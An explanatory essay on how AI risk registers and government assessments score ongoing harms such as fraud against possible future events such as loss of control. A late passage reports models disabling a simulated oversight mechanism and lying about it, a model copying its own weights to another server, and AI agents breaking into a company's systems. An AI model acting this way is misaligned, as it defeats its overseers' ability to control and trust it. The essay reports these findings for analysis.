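# How AI risk registers score ongoing harms and possible future events

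## What a risk register scores, and why harms already under way fit it badly

A risk register is a list of things that could go wrong for a project, an organisation or a whole country. Each entry usually has a short description, scores for how likely the event is and how bad it would be, the person responsible (the "owner") and the measures they plan to take. Banks, hospitals and ministries kept such lists long before artificial intelligence, and many now keep them for AI. In an AI register, fraud with cloned voices, biased hiring decisions, a power cut after a cyberattack and the loss of human control over an AI system may appear in neighbouring rows.

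Scores let people compare the risks on a register. The UK government's *Orange Book*, its general guidance on risk management for public bodies, says that every risk on a list may be important, but that without a common standard nobody can compare them or add them up. So whoever keeps the register gives each risk one number for likelihood and one for impact, multiplies the two, and sorts the list by the result. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), both numbers run from 1 to 5. Suppose a team gives a leak of personal data through its chatbot a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4, for a score of 12. If it gives the supplier's sudden withdrawal of the underlying model a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3, that risk scores 6 and ranks below the leak. Managers then compare each score with their "risk appetite", the amount of risk they are prepared to live with, and decide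 whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

This is a sensible way to deal with a fire or a supplier's bankruptcy, which might or might not happen. It fits several of the best-known AI risks badly because they are already happening.

### Ongoing harms, contingent events and threshold crossings

An *ongoing harm* is one that is already occurring, so the open questions are how much of it there is, how fast it is changing and whom it affects. AI-enabled fraud is an example. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises victims' reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, records 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. In these scams, criminals advertise false opportunities with AI-generated videos of celebrities and use chat software to hold thousands of different conversations at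 once. The losses caused by AI could be higher than reported, because the FBI thinks many victims never realise that AI was involved, or lower, because some victims who mentioned AI would presumably have been defrauded without it.

A *contingent event* has not happened and may never happen, so it makes sense to ask how probable it is. An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure is the obvious AI example, but the entry now needs careful wording because such attacks have been reported. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reported in August 2026 that US agencies had warned of hackers using AI-generated scripts against the small industrial computers that run pumps and similar equipment. The agencies called this "an active threat" and no longer a theoretical one. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) connected the same kind of device with a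 wave of attacks on US water systems, which in some towns altered the water pressure and led officials to advise residents to boil their water as a precaution. In November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure.

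So "AI-assisted attack on infrastructure", taken literally, now describes an ongoing harm, though a limited one so far. An AI-assisted attack that causes a large and lasting outage is still only a possible future event. One example would be an attack that leaves a million people without electricity for a week before the end of 2030. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) considered a major attack on the US power grid in late November, which was still hypothetical at the time. The United States had just gone through more than a week of outages at banks, airports and technology companies, and officials had found no evidence that the failures were malicious.

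A *threshold crossing* is a contingent event in which an ongoing harm grows past a stated level by a stated date. An example is "Fraud losses double within three years." Nobody doubts that fraud will continue, but it is uncertain whether losses will double in that time, which would take growth of about 26% a year. Losses from internet crime of all kinds that victims reported to the FBI did double, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025, an increase that Kirschner (2026) also noted in an account of the figures for consumers. At the end of 2022, someone compiling a register could have properly assigned a probability to "reported losses at least double by 2025", which turned out to be true by a small margin.

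How likely such a crossing looks depends heavily on which data series the entry names. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that British payment fraud grew 8% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, a pace at which it would double in about nine years. For AI-related fraud in the United States, there is only one year of data and so no trend, because the FBI did not record the label in earlier years. Even with a second year of data, part of any rise may come from victims learning to recognise cloned voices rather than from more fraud.

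### Filling in the row for fraud

Suppose an official at a national agency has to enter AI-enabled fraud in the register. On the FBI's figures, it happened about 61 times a day in 2025, so its likelihood score is 5. The score will still be 5 next year whether police halve the number of cases or the number triples, so readers can't tell from it whether the fraud is becoming more or less common.

A *rate* is how often a harm occurs, or how much loss it causes, per unit of time. If cases arrive independently at a steady rate *r*, the probability of at least one case in a period of length *T* is 1 − e^(−*rT*). For a disaster that strikes on average once in fifty years, the probability over the next five years is 9.5%, and doubling the rate nearly doubles it, to 18%. The probability of an ongoing harm is already practically 100%, so it can't rise even if the rate does. For example, if fraud occurs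 at 61 cases a day, at least one case tomorrow is practically certain, and doubling the rate doesn't change that.

A likelihood score means little without a *time horizon*, the period over which someone judges likelihood and impact. By the same formula, the once-in-fifty-years disaster has a probability of 9.5% over five years and 39% over twenty-five. For fraud, a longer horizon leaves the probability unchanged but increases the size, from $893 million over one year to about $4.5 billion over five if nothing changes. If two entries in the same list use different horizons, or leave theirs unstated, their scores are not comparable. The error affects likelihood for possible future events and size for ongoing harms.

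The impact score can capture an ongoing harm only if everyone agrees which impact it measures. It could measure the average loss per AI-related complaint to the FBI, about $40,000, which is disastrous for a household but minor for a country. It could also measure the year's total losses. The UK government's Orange Book instead tells officials to rate the most severe scenario that is still credible. That is reasonable for an event that may or may not happen, but for fraud it produces a score for some very bad future year, and the present level of harm appears in neither the likelihood column nor the impact column. The guidance also asks for each risk to be described as a cause, an event and its consequences. For AI-enabled fraud, the cause (cheap, convincing fakes) and the consequences (lost savings) are easy to write down, but there is no single event to put between them, since the complaints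 alone account for 22,364 events in one year.

An official would want to know the rate, trend and distribution of fraud. British data show how much an official can learn from these measures, although the data cover all payment fraud, with or without AI. The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), separates unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment (with stolen card details, for example), from authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. The table gives UK Finance's figures for 2025 and those Business Quarter gave for the first half of 2026, with changes from the same period a year earlier.

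| Type of fraud | Cases, 2025 | Losses, 2025 | Losses, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 3.81 million (up 11%) | £703.4 million (down 5%) | £343.5 million (down 2%) |
| Authorised push payment | 248,070 (up 7%) | £576.4 million (up 19%) | £316 million (up 22%) |

In 2025 unauthorised fraud became more frequent but less costly. Authorised fraud has a fifteenth as many cases, but its losses are catching up and, at their latest pace, would double in about three and a half years. Within authorised fraud, UK Finance recorded a 40% rise in losses to investment scams in 2025 and a 12% fall in losses to criminals posing as banks or the police. A register that scores "payment fraud" as almost certain omits all these differences, which someone deciding where to send investigators would need to know.

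The two scores omit the distribution of harm more completely than any other information. People aged 60 and over made 14% of the AI-related complaints in the FBI's 2025 data but bore 39% of the losses. Their average loss was about $112,000, against $28,000 for all other complainants. Refunds also affect who bears the loss. British banks refund almost all unauthorised fraud, but in 2025 they reimbursed only 61% of what victims lost by authorising payments themselves, so victims bear a larger share of the losses in one row of the table than in the other.

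Harms already under way fit a register badly when its likelihood score stands for a probability. This matters because the score helps to decide a risk's rank, but it is not an objection to keeping registers. The UK government's Orange Book allows likelihood to be "a probability or a frequency over a given time period", and a frequency would suit fraud well. It also recommends that risk reports show trends. Project managers often keep a separate log of "issues", problems that have already occurred.

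### When one phrase covers two kinds of entry

Registers often do not make clear whether an entry describes an ongoing harm or a possible future event. "AI disinformation" may mean the false articles, fake images and cloned voices that circulate today, or it may mean one future election overturned by a fabricated recording. To assess the ongoing harm, a sensible assessor asks how much false content people see and how many of them believe it, whereas assessing the election requires estimating its probability. Two assessors could give the entry impact scores of 2 and 5 and both be right about the meaning they had in mind, but the average of their scores would not describe either one.

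*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous reasons and may revise their answers. In it, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over five years on a scale from negligible to catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths). They rated "false information", which was a single item, among the five most severe. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have imagined different causal routes to the same level of harm. They also take the wide spread of the ratings to suggest uncertainty about the size of a harm "rather than its occurrence". That interpretation fits deepfake fraud, which they list among the harms people already suffer daily. It fits the use of an AI-designed weapon less well, because much of the experts' disagreement there is about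 whether it will happen at all.

### Two definitions of risk

Part of the problem is how "risk" is defined. The UK government's AI toolkit defines it as "a potential future event that affects your objectives". Read literally, this excludes the harm done by a recruitment system that already rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Yet the toolkit's list of questions for finding risks includes one, in the present tense, about whether the system displays bias toward certain groups. A team that answers the questions honestly will therefore identify ongoing harms that do not meet the definition.

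ISO 31000, the main international standard on risk management, defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is a deviation from the expected, for better or worse (ISO, 2018). Other bodies have adopted this definition, including the European Union Agency for Railways in its *Risk* glossary entry. The Orange Book also uses it, so it is slightly odd that the AI toolkit, which was written to align with the Orange Book, uses a narrower one.

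Under the ISO definition, an ongoing harm is still a risk to the extent that its future size is uncertain. A bank might expect to lose £10 million to cloned-voice fraud next year, but think the loss could be anywhere from £6 million to £20 million. The fraud is certain, but the bank does not know how much it will cost, and that uncertainty affects its objectives. Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to describe what worries people about fraud better than uncertainty about whether it will occur.

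If risk is deviation from the expected, however, the expected £10 million is not part of it. On a strict reading, a harm that cost exactly £10 million every year would be a cost but not a risk. The ISO definition therefore gives a reason to list ongoing harms but covers only the uncertain part of them, and a register needs the certain part too if it is to show how bad things are. The wider definition also changes little in practice. A note to it adds that people usually express risk in terms of sources, potential events, consequences and likelihood, which leads back to the two familiar columns for likelihood and consequence.

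Documents from the governments, companies and researchers who assess AI risks can show whether they separate ongoing harms from possible future events. It is less clear whether failing to do so matters. A harm that is certain arguably deserves the top likelihood score, and fraud scored 5 for likelihood still moves up or down the list with its impact. But multiplying two small whole numbers can put entries in a different order from their expected losses (each possible loss times its probability), and the people who choose the numbers may not judge a harm that occurs daily and an unlikely disaster by the same standard.

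## What government risk assessments do with AI

In 2020 the UK government still scored long-term problems and emergencies on the same grid. Since 2023 it has assessed them in separate documents, with AI mostly among the long-term problems. Four British documents now deal with AI risks. The National Risk Register covers emergencies, the Chronic Risks Analysis covers long-term problems, the science department keeps a register for AI alone, and the AI Risk Management Toolkit helps government teams that build or buy AI systems.

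### Long-term problems on the emergency grid

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the latest public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that rates the most serious risks to the country. In 2021 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the assessment, asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method used for the 2019 edition. The Academy's *Building resilience* describes that method. Departments first wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that was still plausible, for each of more than 130 risks. They then estimated the probability that this scenario would occur within the next year. They scored its impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services, and combined the seven scores into one. The results went onto a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of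 impact. The boundaries between the likelihood levels were 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%.

The grid in the 2020 register listed 38 risks. They included antimicrobial resistance (the spread of infections that drugs no longer cure), poor air quality and three kinds of serious and organised crime, as well as earthquakes, storms and attacks on transport. Antimicrobial resistance and serious and organised crime were new to the grid that year.

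The likelihood of an earthquake has a clear meaning on such a grid. But drug-resistant infections already kill people every year, so an official who wants to give them a likelihood must first make up an event, such as a year in which deaths double. The score then depends on which event the official chooses. For the same risk, a 10% rise in deaths might be almost certain and a tenfold rise almost impossible.

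In British government usage, an *acute risk* is a discrete event severe enough to need an emergency response, and a *chronic risk* is a long-term challenge that erodes the economy, community, way of life or national security. The Royal Academy of Engineering consulted more than 130 people and bodies, including government departments and the local forums that plan for emergencies. It concluded that the two kinds of risk were hard to compare because a chronic risk usually has no discrete event from which to build a worst case. Local planners found the chronic entries confusing, and some users likened the exercise to comparing apples and oranges. The Academy recommended that the national assessment focus on acute risks and that officials assess chronic risks through "a separate but linked process".

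The government followed that advice in the 2023 register. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*, the findings of the review, led by one of the university's engineers, fed into the changes. The Cabinet Office gave a narrower reason than the Academy's for leaving out chronic risks. It said it wanted to make the register as usable as possible for "resilience practitioners", the people who prepare for emergencies. A county's emergency planner can rehearse a flood but can do little with even a well-scored entry on antimicrobial resistance.

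The 2023 register described AI's risks as "spanning chronic and acute", Tech Monitor reported, but the examples it gave were both gradual: more misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that AI was missing from the acute risks even though it could make accidents and cyberattacks worse.

### How AI enters the emergency list

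The 2026 register has 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) reported that seven of the risks were new and that the government saw AI as accelerating the sophistication and spread of cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* noted that some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a cyberattack on water infrastructure, a failure of widely used computer systems and interference in democracy among the new entries. None of the seven is an AI emergency as such, but the guide names "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk.

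AI therefore affects the emergency list through other entries. Each time officials update the list, the department responsible for a risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, make the acute event worse. The guide describes in words how AI does this for cyberattacks. AI can automate the launch of an attack, which makes attacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out.

This link is sensible, but the likelihood score is too coarse to show much of AI's effect. The third of the register's five likelihood levels runs from 1% to 5%. If AI raised the probability of a major cyberattack from 1.2% to 4.8%, the risk would quadruple but the score would stay at 3. A smaller rise, from 4.8% to 5.2%, would move the score to 4. To see how AI has changed the risk of cyberattack, a reader would need the probabilities from before and after the change.

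Differences in time horizon also make the scores hard to compare. Officials judge non-malicious risks over five years and malicious ones, such as cyberattacks, over two, because malicious threats change faster. If an industrial accident and a cyberattack each have a 2% chance of happening in any one year, the accident has a 9.6% chance over five years, which scores 4, and the attack has a 4% chance over two years, which scores 3. The attack scores lower only because officials assess it over a shorter period. The five likelihood levels are also the same as in 2020, when officials assessed every risk over one year, so the same accident would have scored 3 then.

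The register does handle one kind of ongoing harm well. For cyberattacks, officials score the worst plausible attack. Cyberattacks happen every day, so the probability of "a cyberattack" would be useless, the same problem that made fraud so hard to score. An attack of the worst plausible severity may or may not come within two years, so officials can score its likelihood, much as they could for a threshold crossing. The score leaves out the many smaller attacks. That is probably acceptable for an emergency planner, but a minister dividing money between everyday cybercrime and preparation for a catastrophe would need figures for both.

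### The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis

In July 2025, two years after removing the chronic entries, the UK Government replaced them with the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), its first assessment specifically for medium-term and long-term risks. The analysis covers 26 risks, including climate change, foodborne disease, skills shortages and the "use and capability" of AI.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* gives none of its 26 risks a likelihood or impact score. It says the "systemic and enduring nature" of these risks makes traditional, probabilistic assessments "less effective". Officials instead collected evidence on the present state of each risk and tested that evidence with experts. They used existing government scenarios and workshops to imagine how each risk might develop, and then mapped which risks were likely to affect one another.

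The AI entry begins with current evidence on privacy, copyright, disinformation, fraud, sexual abuse images of children, jobs, energy use and biased outputs that lead to unfair decisions. It then lists vulnerabilities, such as the exposure of repetitive work in finance and insurance to automation, and existing measures, such as the government's AI Security Institute testing advanced models. The last part covers possible future developments under two headings. The "short-term trajectories" are that AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust, especially among people who have lost their jobs, and that easier access to AI could help less sophisticated criminals and attackers. The "longer-term uncertainties" are how many jobs AI will displace or create, and whether an AI arms race between countries will make agreement on misuse harder.

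Dropping the likelihood score avoids giving a meaningless 5 to a harm that is certain, but the analysis doesn't replace it with another measure. The entry's only statistic is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which measures an input to AI rather than harm. Even under the heading of current evidence, most sentences describe what AI *can* do, such as produce biased outputs or help criminals commit fraud. The entry gives no rate, trend or total loss for any of these harms. It covers the distribution of harm slightly better, with a warning that biased data may hurt vulnerable groups most.

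The entry also mixes ongoing harms with events that may never happen. Its map of connections links AI to fraud, which is already happening, and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack, because someone may use advanced AI to design a biological weapon. The probability of such a weapon matters a great deal, but the document's method avoids probabilities.

This mixture comes from the government's definitions. "Acute" and "chronic" describe whether a harm is sudden or drawn out, while "ongoing" and "contingent" describe whether it has begun. Four combinations are possible.

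| Shape of the harm | Already happening | May never happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, needs an emergency response | AI-assisted attacks on water systems | A national power cut caused by an AI-assisted attack |
| Drawn out, erodes over years | AI-enabled fraud, biased decisions | Mass unemployment caused by AI |

Loss of control over AI could belong in either row of the right-hand column. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 distinguished two routes to it. In the active route, an AI system works to undermine the people overseeing it. In the passive route, people stop overseeing systems properly because the decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, they trust the machines too much, or competitors who check less get ahead. The active route could produce a sudden emergency, while the passive one would look more like the erosion that the Chronic Risks Analysis describes.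 The AI entry mentions neither route.

The entry is a snapshot that may not be updated for some time. The government plans a new analysis before the end of the present Parliament, which can run until 2029. That pace may suit antimicrobial resistance, but it seems slow for AI. The Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended basing how often each risk is reviewed on how fast it changes.

### The unpublished register

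On 25 February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a parliamentary question about whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He replied that the register refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's separate AI register covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", including such scenarios. The new National Risk Register, published that summer, did not include a loss-of-control scenario.

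Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, had answered a similar question the previous October about climate tipping points, which are abrupt changes that can follow from slow warming. He said that the register covers discrete events likely within two to five years, and that officials consider long-term trends insofar as they change the likelihood and impact of those events. The same answer fits AI, but it is weak in both cases because existing entries' scores cannot account for a slow trend that could lead to a new kind of emergency.

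The AI register might fill that gap, but outsiders can't judge how well. The Central AI Risk Function, a team in the science department, has kept it since 2023. Saqib Bhatti (2024), then a minister in that department, explained in *Artificial Intelligence* that the team assesses and monitors the risks and finds an owner for each within government. Soon afterwards an MP asked how many risks were on the register. In its reply, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the government gave no number but promised to start publishing the register in spring 2024.

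The government changed after an election that summer. In September the new AI minister, Feryal Clark, said in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the register helped the government to track risks and reduce "their impact and likelihood". In December the science minister, Lord Vallance, said in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks. Neither they nor Jarvis in 2026 pointed to a published version, so the register has apparently remained internal.

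Clark's phrase is the only public hint of how the register works. It suggests the usual two scores, but the ministers' answers give no scale, time horizon or ranking. Nobody outside government can tell whether loss of control has a likelihood score, or whether officials use the same rule to score biased decisions, which they could observe today.

Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, described the main national assessment as classified too. There is a reason for secrecy in some cases, since a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker. But the government publishes likelihood and impact levels for terrorist attacks without publishing the plans behind them, and it could presumably do the same for AI.

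Listing a risk on a register also doesn't show that the government has prepared for it. Another question in February 2026 asked what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. In reply, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cited the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. This kind of research may make loss of control less likely, but Narayan did not name an official in charge, an exercise or a plan for responding if it happens.

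### A toolkit for projects

The AI Risk Management Toolkit of September 2026 is for teams that run a single AI system, such as a chatbot for benefit claims. The UK government defines risk as a "potential future event", which doesn't fit well with the toolkit's questions about present bias. The scoring adds to this problem because fairness is one of the toolkit's nine risk categories, and a team must give every fairness risk a likelihood score, as it would for a fire or a data leak.

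The levels of likelihood differ greatly from those in the National Risk Register.

| Likelihood score | National Risk Register, 2026 | AI toolkit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 5–20% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 20–50% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 50–80% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 80% |
| Period | Five years, or two for malicious risks | None stated |

The toolkit's lowest level covers the first three of the register's levels, so a disaster with a 4% chance and one with a one-in-a-million chance both score 1. The toolkit can distinguish a likely fault from a very likely one, which is what most projects need, but it can hardly rank rare disasters.

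The missing time period matters even more. Suppose an AI system drafts letters to benefit claimants and gets 1% of them badly wrong. If the team takes likelihood to mean the chance that a given letter is wrong, the likelihood score is 1. Over a trial of 20 letters, the chance of at least one bad letter is 18%, and the likelihood score is 2. Over a year in which the system writes 100,000 letters, bad letters are certain and the likelihood score is 5. With an impact score of 3, the same fault gets a total risk score of 3, 6 or 15, and the guidance does not specify which is right. The team does know to expect about 1,000 bad letters a year, and a manager could act on that without any score.

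The score for a possible future event also depends on the period assessed, which each team has to choose for itself. A supplier bankruptcy that happens on average once in twenty years scores 1 over one year and 3 over five.

Some of the toolkit's wording does suggest rates. It describes level 4 as "likely to occur in many circumstances", which sounds more like a description of how often a fault appears than of whether it will. It also tells teams to run experiments before launch to learn how often problems arise, and to measure whether a model gives worse results for a particular group. A team that follows this advice will have good data on an ongoing harm, but must then fit it into a band of probabilities.

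People outside a project can misread its impact scores. The toolkit calls a loss of more than £1 million "catastrophic", its highest level, while the 2020 National Risk Register's economic indicator put any loss below £10 million in its lowest level. The difference is reasonable, since a loss that ruins a project may have little effect on the country. But the government encourages departments to share their logs of AI risks with the Central AI Risk Function, the team that keeps the national AI register. If a department sends only a score of 20, that team can't tell whether it means a national danger or an expensive software failure.

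### Other ways for governments to assess AI

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives probabilities to statements rather than to risks. *Impact of AI on Cyber Threat from Now to 2027* (2025) uses a vocabulary shared by British intelligence analysts, in which each phrase stands for a probability range. For example, "almost certain" means 95% or more, and "unlikely" means 25–35%. The agency judged it almost certain that AI would keep making parts of hacking more effective, and so make attacks more frequent and intense. It judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027.

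The first of these judgements is about a trend and the second is about an event, but the same vocabulary works for both because the agency asked how likely cyberattacks are to increase, not how likely they are to occur. Officials could ask the same about fraud. However, the wording doesn't specify the size of the increase. The first judgement would be true whether attacks rose by 2% or tenfold, so readers can't use it to compare cybercrime with anything else. A threshold, such as "attacks will double by 2027", would fix this.

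Since 2023, the Dutch data protection authority has published a report on the risks of AI and algorithms about every six months. Each report covers general developments and has chapters on particular uses, but does not rank a fixed list of risks. For the February 2025 edition, the authority tested nine chatbot apps that offer companionship or help with mental health, and found that their answers could be unnuanced and harmful, especially to people in crisis. This approach suits ongoing harms well because officials can examine products in use and return to a subject as it changes. It is less helpful to a minister who must choose between two risks, because the chapters have no common measure. It also disadvantages risks that have not yet produced any cases to examine.

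The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards, listed 12 risks in its *Generative AI Profile* (2024). They include confident false answers, harmful bias, threats to privacy and easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons. The institute included only risks for which it found existing evidence and left out speculative ones from more advanced future systems. It suggested actions for each risk but did not score the risks.

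An evidence rule keeps a list from filling up with imagined disasters, but it also favours ongoing harms, which produce evidence simply by occurring. An unprecedented event can qualify only if its early stages produce evidence. The weapons entry qualified because researchers can test what a model tells people about pathogens long before anyone uses the answer. Loss of control can be partly tested in the same way, and the AI Security Institute studies whether models have the abilities they would need to escape human control. A profile from 2024 can't reflect what such tests have found since, so it needs frequent updates to avoid excluding risks that are no longer speculative.

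### Whether the lists should be separate

The best argument for the British separation is that the old grid required officials to estimate how probable antimicrobial resistance was in the next year, which nobody could do. Whatever number they chose depended on their scenario and revealed little about the disease, so removing the entry lost nothing of value. Emergency planners also gained a list containing only risks they can prepare for.

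The government's reason for avoiding probabilities is less convincing when applied to the whole chronic list. Fraud isn't hard to count, but it is hard to put a probability on AI's long-run effect on employment, where even the direction of the change is disputed. Ongoing harms often have better data than emergencies because they persist, but the government relies on workshops and scenarios and makes little use of this data in the AI entry.

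Putting all of AI on the chronic list also left possible AI emergencies without a public scenario of their own. Each scenario on the National Risk Register comes with a worst case to plan for, a department that must lead the response, and local bodies that know their part in it. The government partly addresses this gap by preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of power or water. An AI-assisted attack on the grid would require much the same generators and water tankers as a storm. But stockpiles and shelters would not meet the recommendations on loss of control that the research organisation RAND prepared for the government in 2025. As summarised by the House of Lords Library, these were to agree on how to detect a loss of control, decide in advance who must be told, and have rapid means of containing the system.

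The House of Lords Library reported that experts disagree about when active loss of control will become a significant risk, "if ever". A defender of the present arrangement could cite this uncertainty, but the register already has an entry for "disease X", a pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. The government gives it a 5–25% likelihood over five years and assumes that up to half the population falls ill. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, named loss of control as a potential future risk in October 2025. In a House of Lords exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces, a member quoted the AI Security Institute's warning that the worst case could be catastrophic and irreversible.

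Disease X is only partly comparable to losing control of AI, because past pandemics give officials some idea of how often new ones come, and there is no such record for loss of control. The Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government not to set priorities mainly by likelihood, since for many risks nobody can estimate it with confidence, and to look at impact and preparedness instead. It proposed a trial of a new grid with those two axes. A loss-of-control scenario would rank high on such a grid, because its worst case is extreme and Narayan's answer suggests that preparation for it has hardly begun. But any sufficiently frightening scenario would also rank high, however unlikely. Officials would still need some judgement of probability to decide which scenarios are worth planning for, even if it is only a rough minimum and plays no part in the ranking afterwards.

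Separating chronic risks from emergencies also means that the chronic risks can't be ranked, either against emergencies or against each other. The Chronic Risks Analysis presents AI, plant pests and money laundering as serious but doesn't show which is worst. A harm that is certain can be ranked by its size, without a likelihood score. British payment fraud of all kinds, for example, cost about £1.28 billion in 2025. That would have been level D, the second highest of five, on the economic indicator of the 2020 register, and a harm of that size occurs every year. The government could give each chronic risk a similar annual figure, with its trend, and leave the likelihood column empty. It would first have to split up the AI entry, since no single figure could cover biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud and a possible arms race.

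## International reports and the records of actual incidents

A risk register could give an ongoing harm an annual figure and a trend instead of a likelihood score, but only if somebody collects the data. International expert reviews of the research and international databases of past incidents might provide that data.

The best-known review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers research published before December 2025 on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Bengio and colleagues begin their chapter on risks by stating that these systems are "already causing real-world harm", and add that more capable AI may bring risks that have not yet materialised. They group risks by how the harm arises rather than by whether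 it has happened yet, and each of their three groups includes both current harms and possible future ones.

| Group | Already happening | May never happen |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams and fake sexual images | A biological weapon made with AI's help |
| Malfunctions | Invented facts and faulty code | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks, from wide adoption | Less demand for junior writers | Large falls in employment and wages |

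Sorting by cause suits a scientific review, since preventing misuse takes different tools from preventing malfunctions, but it is less helpful for setting priorities. Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk's inclusion doesn't mean it is likely or severe, and they neither score nor rank the risks, unlike the UN's Global Risk Report, which relies on a survey. They also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. They left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, to other assessments. An official who used the 2026 edition as a checklist would therefore miss several harms that are already happening.

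### Fake sexual images and loss of control

As evidence of harm from fake sexual images of real people, Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. They call the occurrence of such harms, along with AI-enabled scams and blackmail, "well-documented", but say that systematic data on prevalence and severity is limited.

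Even their better figures aren't rates. The 2.2% has no time period, so it doesn't show how many people become victims in a year. Another estimate, that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, could stay the same even if the number of videos doubled.

The evidence on loss of control comes mostly from laboratories. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In one experiment, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it identified as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Bengio and colleagues think a real loss of control would require a system to have sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them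 against human control, and a setting that gave it the opportunity, all at the same time.

The wording is more tentative where there is less evidence. Loss-of-control scenarios are "hypothesised", and "some experts" consider them implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because the outcome could be so severe. According to the report, current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but those abilities were improving. For example, the length of software task that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

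Bengio and colleagues give no probability for either risk. The omission matters for loss of control, because "sufficiently likely" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in five, but not for fake sexual images, which are certain to continue. They cite a numerical forecast elsewhere, from a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts' median scenario had AI using 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Even if experts disagree so deeply about loss of control that an average would describe nobody's opinion, a range would tell a minister more than the statement that opinion "varies greatly".

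Part of this assessment is now out of date. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026) that, in the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chairs the Safety Report, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Safety Report had set out much the same three conditions in February.

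Whether the breach was a loss of control depends on the definition. The UN panel uses the term for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which might include a breach that people eventually halt. Under the Safety Report's definition, the same breach is at most a near miss, because people regained control. A register that doesn't state its definition could list loss of control as something that has already happened or as something that never has. The panel separates what the incident showed from what might follow. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

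### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries, has built its vocabulary around the difference between what happened and what could have happened. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) starts from the contrast between actual and potential harm. beSpacific, a research site, quotes its central definition. An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

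- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A *serious incident* involves worse harm of the same kinds, such as a death, and an *AI disaster* is worse still. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so. The trade body techUK describes a *serious AI hazard* as one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

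These definitions suit ongoing harms better than the UK toolkit's "potential future event" does. A recruitment system that keeps rejecting qualified women is a "circumstance", so it counts as an incident even if nobody identifies a single moment of harm. The definition of a hazard is looser because "plausibly" has no threshold. An accident with a 30% chance of happening and one with a 0.001% chance could both qualify.

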